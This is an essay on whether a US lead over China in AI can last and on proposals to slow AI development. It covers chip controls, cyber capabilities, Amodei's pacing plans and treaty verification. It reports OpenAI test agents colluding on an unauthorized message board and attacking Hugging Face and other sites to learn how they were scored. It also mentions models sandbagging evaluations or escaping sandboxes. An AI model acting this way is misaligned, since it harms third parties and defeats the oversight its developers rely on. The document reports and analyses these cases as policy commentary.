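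Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old speed. If the follower's research doesn't speed up, the follower will only have reached the point where the leader began to accelerate. The leader's advantage will have grown from six months to five years of progress at the old speed.

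The table shows this case and four others. Figures are months of progress at the old rate, counted from the follower's starting point.

| What happens over six months | Leader reaches | Follower reaches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up, tenfold | 66 | 6 | 60 |
| Only the leader speeds up, threefold | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Leader speeds up tenfold, follower fivefold | 66 | 30 | 36 |
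| Both speed up tenfold | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up tenfold, follower copies its work after two months | 66 | 46 | 20 |

If both sides speed up together, the gap stays at six months. Copying helps less than one might expect. A follower that always has what the leader had two months ago stays two months behind, but each of those months now brings as much progress as ten months did before.

Even in the first case, the leader's opportunity may be short. After six months, the follower reaches the level at which the leader's research took off. If it can automate its own research in the same way, it will need another six months to get to where the leader is now. The leader would have advanced further by then, but it would have each new ability for at most six months before its rival did, which is plenty of time for a cyberattack but very little for building an army of drones.

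So far there is only partial evidence of such an acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text before their later training. It estimated that this measure had improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Progress in the finished models' abilities had not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

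Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI needs for AI research were becoming harder to measure. That makes it harder for anyone, including a rival government, to tell which row of the table the world is in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* helps somewhat by reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, though a government that feared a sudden American breakthrough would still have to believe the figures.

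The follower would probably speed up somewhat, because American companies sell access to their models and Chinese developers already use them in their own research. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best research model in-house, but it would give up the income from selling the model, and its rivals might take the secrecy as a sign that it was seeking dominance.

### Why chips have not produced a longer lead

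The United States has a far larger lead in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that American developers would have about 11 times as much computing power as Chinese developers if Washington tightened its export controls.

The Huawei figure compares two manufacturers. It leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a broader measure in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief*: the share of the world's AI computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022. The United States received 72 percent and China about 10 percent, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

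The computing power added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's supply grew that fast, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American level. Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must be making up for most of the shortage in other ways.

Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models on restricted American chips in South East Asia. Those chips would not count towards China's 10 percent. Anthropic also cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that it could not legally buy.

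Kaplan's figures suggest another reason. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. By a rough estimate, many companies could do that many. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so about 32,000 of them could do 10^26 in three months.

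If a server with eight such chips costs $300,000, the $2.5 billion at issue in the Supermicro smuggling case would buy more than 60,000 chips, enough for two training runs of this size at once. Export controls would have to let almost no chips through to keep a determined developer below that threshold.

Kaplan was describing most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. Another reader noted in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, might have used more. A developer also needs chips for the many experiments before a successful training run, and to run the model afterwards. Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in ideas, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods.

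Chips would matter most if AI took over the research. If China stole a model that could do an AI researcher's work, and both countries devoted all their chips to running it, a seven-to-one advantage in chips would let the United States run 700,000 copies for every 100,000 in China. The United States would have far more researchers, even though China's would be just as good. This is the best argument for expecting export controls to preserve a lead, but it also means the present gap of a few months is a poor guide to how much the controls could achieve.

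### How methods and models spread

In May, Anthropic wrote that most of the gains in AI had historically come from using more computing power. By December, Kaplan was giving more weight to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. The more progress depends on algorithms, the harder it is for a country to keep a lead, because it can stop a shipment of chips at the border more easily than it can stop a method from spreading through published papers or researchers who change jobs.

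Developers also improve models after basic training, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and software rewards good results. Radar Digital reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies used different data and test settings, so comparisons between them are rough. Still, a follower with a mediocre basic model can evidently gain a lot from later training.

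Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, is another shortcut. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher as saying that Chinese laboratories use it to avoid building their own supply of training data. But a follower can't imitate a model it has no access to, so distillation can only bring it close to the best public model, which may be some way behind what the leader uses internally. Distillation also takes a fair number of chips, so tighter export controls would make it less effective.

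Some methods are less useful to a country with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A country limited to small runs could copy the technique and still gain little from it. But if the best models take fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, Chinese developers can already train at the scale where most such techniques become useful.

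Stealing the model's weights would be quicker than any of these, because the copy would immediately work as well as the original. The leader may not notice the theft. Better security would protect a lead, but it would also weaken MAIM.

### Does a better model give a decisive cyber advantage?

AI has changed cybersecurity faster than any other part of the military balance. Claude Mythos Preview, which helped Firefox's developers fix many bugs in the spring of 2026, scored 165 on Epoch AI's security index in October, still ahead of the best open model's 160.

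Researchers at Epoch AI then tested what an attacker could do with the weaker model. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. Working in a closed test environment without human help, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to break into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could copy files from a visitor's computer. The researchers could not get the same result with Google's Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues think that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

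This result weakens the idea that the country with the best model can keep its advantage by repairing its own software first. In the test, the weaker model could see where to look from the defenders' own fixes, and it only had to act before users installed them. A country that used a better model to find thousands of flaws and then published the repairs would give its rivals thousands of clues. Once everyone had updated, everyone else's systems would be safer too, because Chinese and American offices run much of the same software.

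A government could instead keep the flaws secret and save them for an attack, as Jim Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would require. But its own hospitals and power companies would remain exposed to the same flaws, and its rivals might find them within about six months as their models caught up. A short lead could be enough for one devastating surprise attack. To keep the other country from recovering, the attacker would have to find new flaws faster than its victim could repair the damage and close the old ones.

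The defence contractor Booz Allen argues for a lasting lead, which it calls "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading AI model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network without help, and that in August suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. The company sells cyber services to the US government and would profit from the effort it recommends. The paper also finds that both American and Chinese models have significant attacking skills, which makes a lasting lead look difficult. It adds that the danger depends on the whole system around a model, including its tools and how much it may do alone. A country with a slightly worse model but better tools might therefore be the stronger attacker.

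In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws that overstretched emergency security teams in the autumn of 2026. He expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. The rise is partly good news, because defenders can now fix those flaws. But while they work through the backlog, countries with good AI will have more ways to harm one another, including those some months behind the leader.

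### From AGI to military power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks what would follow for the United States and China. The paper concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A government would have to find tasks that AGI could perform and that were worth the cost compared with other ways of doing them, and sometimes it would fail to find any.

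The report lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over what people around the world read and believe, new military abilities, loss of control, and effects on domestic politics. The last two could weaken the country that built the system, because loss of control would hurt it and mass unemployment could divide it politically.

A country might struggle to turn a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons. Suppose a new drone normally takes 12 months to design and 24 to produce in large numbers. If AGI cut the design work to one month, the fleet would be ready after 25 months instead of 36, but a rival six months behind in AI would have its own AGI long before then. Except where new software was enough, AGI would also have to speed up factories, mines and power stations to produce a long lead in weapons.

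CNAS also doubts there will be a clear moment when one country has AGI and the other does not. AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight. A leader might then fail to recognize its advantage in time to use it, and a rival might panic over an advantage that does not exist. China adds to the uncertainty because AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not dominate Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's.

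The think tank describes its method as informed speculation, so its doubts are no more proof than Amodei's forecasts are. But it advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and to hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China. American strategists evidently don't think a country that fell behind would have to accept its position, and Chinese strategists have every reason to make the same plans.

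### What nobody has measured

No public test measures whether AI could disable a nuclear power's forces, which is what a strategic monopoly would require. Hacking benchmarks cover skills such as breaking into websites, analysing unfamiliar programs and cracking codes. A model's score on these benchmarks doesn't indicate how well it could find a nuclear power's submarines, because that depends on sensors and on how sound travels through water.

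The attacker would also need far more reliability than any AI test comes close to demonstrating. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers on land, and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all 54 is 0.99^54, or about 58 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of disabling all 54, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent against each, and it could not rehearse on the real targets.

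This calculation would change if one flaw in a command system could stop every launch order at once, because the attacker would have to succeed only once. Governments keep the details of those systems secret, and any country that found such a flaw would keep quiet about it. The public record is therefore too incomplete to rule out a disarming attack, but nothing in it suggests that a lead of a few months in AI models would make one possible.

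## Can rival powers agree to slow down, and would a leader lose its lead?

Eric Schmidt, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all reject a pause that one side could ignore. Schmidt and his co-authors called a voluntary moratorium unenforceable, and Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everybody else joined. On 7 December Amodei said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

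No government is offering such a freeze, so the practical dispute is about what a leading country should do in the meantime. It might be able to slow down without losing its lead, but trying to keep that lead might make an agreement harder to reach.

### Why the laboratories began to talk about slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter about "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. By mid-September the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis by Leicht and Singer (2026).

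*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives the letter qualified support. It finds good evidence that AI research is moving towards full automation, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It recommends preparing anyway, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new datacentres.

The letter appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Amodei described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

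The agents' other targets over the summer included a German software wiki, which they used as a message board, and an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought.

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later.

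### Amodei's September plan

Amodei worried about recursive self-improvement as well as the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors.

He saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty to study in current models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems behave as intended.

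His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

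For the agreement among democracies, Amodei favours checkpoints based on what a model can do. A model able to break out of common sandboxes, the closed environments developers use for testing, would need certified evidence of good behaviour before release. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology industry commentary *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei thinks companies could get around limits on computing power or on their use of AI in research more easily than these checkpoints.

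Parekh also describes the four agreements with China that Amodei considered. Amodei thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible, but that it would be hard to give real power to a global body that tests models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement seemed barely possible to him, and a full pause seemed unlikely any time soon.

Amodei modeled the speed limit on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missile launchers in the 1970s. Each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but satellites can't show how much of its research a laboratory has handed over to AI. A speed limit would therefore need much more intrusive checks than SALT did.

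Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This claim depends on his plan to slow down only as far as the lead over China allowed.

### What the other companies offered

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, replied that "Dario is right". Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman also agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Altman accepted at least one immediate setback for OpenAI, saying that safety concerns would delay its sale of shares to the public.

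Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. They also have no shared idea of what they would slow down. In the Carnegie analysis, Leicht asks whether an agreement would apply to models' capabilities, to computing power, or to how companies divide resources between running current models and developing new ones.

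On 30 November, The Next Web reported, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower score. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it is a single number that companies already track during training.

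But perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model dangerous. Kaplan objected that companies could easily game a limit on perplexity, and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own models had shown that later training can add abilities while hardly changing how well a model predicts text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking.

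### Speed limits in law

Also on 30 November, Amodei published a sequel that proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes them. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess a model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed private testers could block training as well as release.
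- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- **A speed limit:** a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** a developer could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

These rules would reach work inside the laboratory, which Hassabis's tests before release would mostly miss.

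Anthropic also took some steps voluntarily. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly little. The Swedish mathematician compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

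Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would come between the take-off of recursive self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with their previous model during each wait. Still, the proposed law might achieve what Amodei wants, whereas the voluntary version clearly would not.

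The longer delay makes Amodei's promise about the American lead harder to keep. He says that US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If China did not slow down and nothing else changed, a delay of 12 to 18 months could erase that lead.

### A change of speed or a change of goal?

In January 2026, Amodei thought a substantial slowdown untenable. He has since become much more open to one, but his support for an American lead has not changed. His November essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build it before democracies do. His recent willingness to join a verified global freeze is consistent with "infeasible" but harder to reconcile with "undesirable". According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also supports three bills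 to tighten chip controls. Wanting to slow down gives him another reason to want a large lead, because the lead determines how much time democracies can safely take.

Amodei still supports the goal of the entente view but now wants to pursue it more slowly. A slower pace may ease China's fear of an accident without easing its fear of defeat.

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last decades. His Plan C is for a world in which nobody can arrange one. The leading companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, "burn the lead" on safety research, and release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if the race continues. He criticizes people who want safety-minded companies to stop on their own with no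 plan for what happens next.

Amodei's programme prepares for Plan C while leaving room for Plan A, but the two conflict. A coalition needs a lead before it can use that lead to slow down, and it keeps its lead by denying chips to China, which makes China less inclined to trust a global deal. To Beijing, Plan C also looks like a race that ends with a rival's superintelligence, even if that superintelligence is better behaved.

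### What inspectors would have to check

What inspectors need to see depends on what the countries agree to limit.

| Agreed limit | What inspectors need to see | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Train in an undeclared datacentre |
| A model's capabilities | The developer's best models, including unreleased ones | Hide a model, or train it to do badly on the tests |
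| A wait before a model does AI research | Daily work inside the laboratory | Describe the research as safety work |

Embedded evaluators are best suited to the third of these. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can remove some confidential details. People who can read the company's internal messages and watch its training runs have a fair chance of noticing if it ignores a waiting period. But they would also need to judge what the research was for, because Anthropic allows safety and security work during its 14-day waiting period, and a method for making a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

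Such access would be much harder to arrange between rival states, because a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic or an American one at DeepSeek could learn the company's best methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. It concedes that verification might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, but recommends the treaty anyway because racing would be worse. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead would see the loss of America's lead as a serious drawback.

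Chip tracking reveals less about a company's methods because it can locate chips without showing what they compute. Schmidt and his co-authors proposed it mainly to stop smuggling. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would also need reliable counts of the chips China makes and those already in circulation.

Even a very good count of AI chips would miss some. Suppose a country has a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and inspectors account for 95 percent of them. The missing 50,000 could perform 10^26 calculations in about two months, which Kaplan says is enough to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. They might draw 70 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial datacentre, so inspectors couldn't identify them by their electricity use. A project with a million chips would need well over a gigawatt and would be far easier to find. Tracking could therefore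 rule out the largest secret projects but not smaller ones.

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists questions that the US government would have to answer before slowing down, including how sure it is that it can see all of China's major projects. It also distinguishes a durable deal from an interim one, under which each country might rely on its own spies and satellites while the two worked out better forms of monitoring. An interim deal would be possible sooner, but each side would have to accept a greater risk of being cheated.

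Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two countries might agree that a model's escape from a laboratory would trigger a halt in similar work. Agreeing on the trigger in advance would help them avoid arguing about it during an emergency. But each country would need to know that the other had stopped, and the warning sign might appear inside a secret project.

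josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, combines methods that one country can use alone with others that need both countries' consent, and imagines governments adopting them after an alarming incident. That order of events is plausible, but it would leave little time to develop the tools. In the Carnegie analysis, Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The employees' letter was right to ask for the tools before a crisis made them urgent.

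### What Trump and Xi produced

President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty, but urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and to start considering how to moderate the speed of development.

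China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls to slow down as "fearmongering", and its commerce ministry attacked the essay. Trump also resisted a slowdown.

The visit led to steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed, and towards further cooperation. A hotline does not limit what either country may build or let either one check the other's laboratories. The two governments are therefore still far from any of the four agreements Amodei considered in September.

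Singer thinks the foreign ministry's answer reflected China's strong opposition to American containment and may not be permanent. China's view could change if its companies found evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, likewise thinks AI safety supporters need to make China "properly scared". Incident reports might help, especially if Chinese laboratories contributed some, since Beijing has little reason to believe an American company that warns of danger while asking Washington to cut off China's chip supply.

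### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against a slowdown. The worry is that the United States would lose its lead. If it is six months ahead and slows to half of China's pace, China catches up in 12 months. If it slows to 80 percent of China's pace, China needs 30 months. A small slowdown is therefore much safer than a large one, but in this simple model any lead eventually disappears if the United States stays slower than China.

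Parrack disputes the assumption that both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, Parrack reckons the laboratory's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models.

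On those figures, an American lab could match its Chinese competitor's speed with less than a third of its own chips. If it used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese lab, it would be roughly 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40 percent of its chips left for safety work or serving customers.

Parrack adds that rushing can cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these delays. It would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could take over much of the lead "overnight".

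China might weaken America's advantage in chips by pooling its own. If it put all its computing power into one project while the Americans divided theirs equally among four companies, each American company would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. By the same rough rule, each American company's research would still be about 1.5 times as fast, but the company would have less to spare for safety. The advantage would shrink further if export controls failed.

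The narrow gap between the countries' models is a better reason for doubt. If American research were almost twice as fast, one might expect a growing lead instead of a gap of a few months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes the small gap to each country's advances quickly spreading to the other or being stolen by its spies. If so, racing helps the leader less than it appears to, because the follower gets much of the benefit.

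If the leader slowed down, a follower that depends on its work would slow down too. China could probably still close most of the gap by copying what American companies had already done. After that, it would have to make its own discoveries with far fewer chips. *America First* asks whether the United States could control the pace of progress by itself, since no other country can produce a frontier model. The United States probably could for a few months, but a slowdown of a year or more would be a gamble on how good Chinese researchers are when they have nobody to copy.

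How much that gamble matters depends on one's view of dominance. Amodei thinks losing the lead would expose democracies to military defeat and take away their time for safety work. The reasoning of Schmidt and his co-authors suggests that rough equality is less alarming and might even reduce China's reasons for sabotage. In their view, a slowdown would be dangerous mainly if it let China get far enough ahead to seek dominance itself.

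### Who would benefit from the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules, or the regulator, to serve themselves. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made that accusation against Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar charge from the other side of politics. He believes Amodei is sincere, but finds that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, which was already winning the commercial race and did not delay its own sale of shares.

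Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. They will depend on the industry if it pays them as well as its own engineers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

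The November essay answers part of this objection by proposing to establish the evaluators in law and let official testers block a model. It also departs from the usual pattern of regulatory capture, in which big companies seek federal rules that override stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei opposes both. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying the rules should not excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care.

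The rules would not apply to start-ups until they came near the frontier, so small companies could still get started, but the rules could make it harder for one to overtake Anthropic. A challenger would have to pay for testing and observe the same waiting periods just as it began to threaten the leaders, while they kept earning money from their existing products. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced his plan and the company's own delays. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the slowdown to ruin the business.

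Antitrust law creates a related problem. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back new products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei wants the government to mediate and to grant an exemption. An exemption broad enough to let companies agree on speed could also help them fix prices or divide up markets, so officials would have to limit it to safety and supervise how companies used it.

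A deal between countries could entrench the leaders too. If every country slowed by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead, and controls on chips would make it harder for China to catch up later. Salib expects China to refuse a deal that keeps it permanently second. A common ceiling on capabilities would be better for China, which could catch up while the United States waited at the ceiling. Amodei's checkpoints would work like this if both countries adopted them and nobody raised the ceiling for years, but the United States would then lose the lead he wants it to keep.
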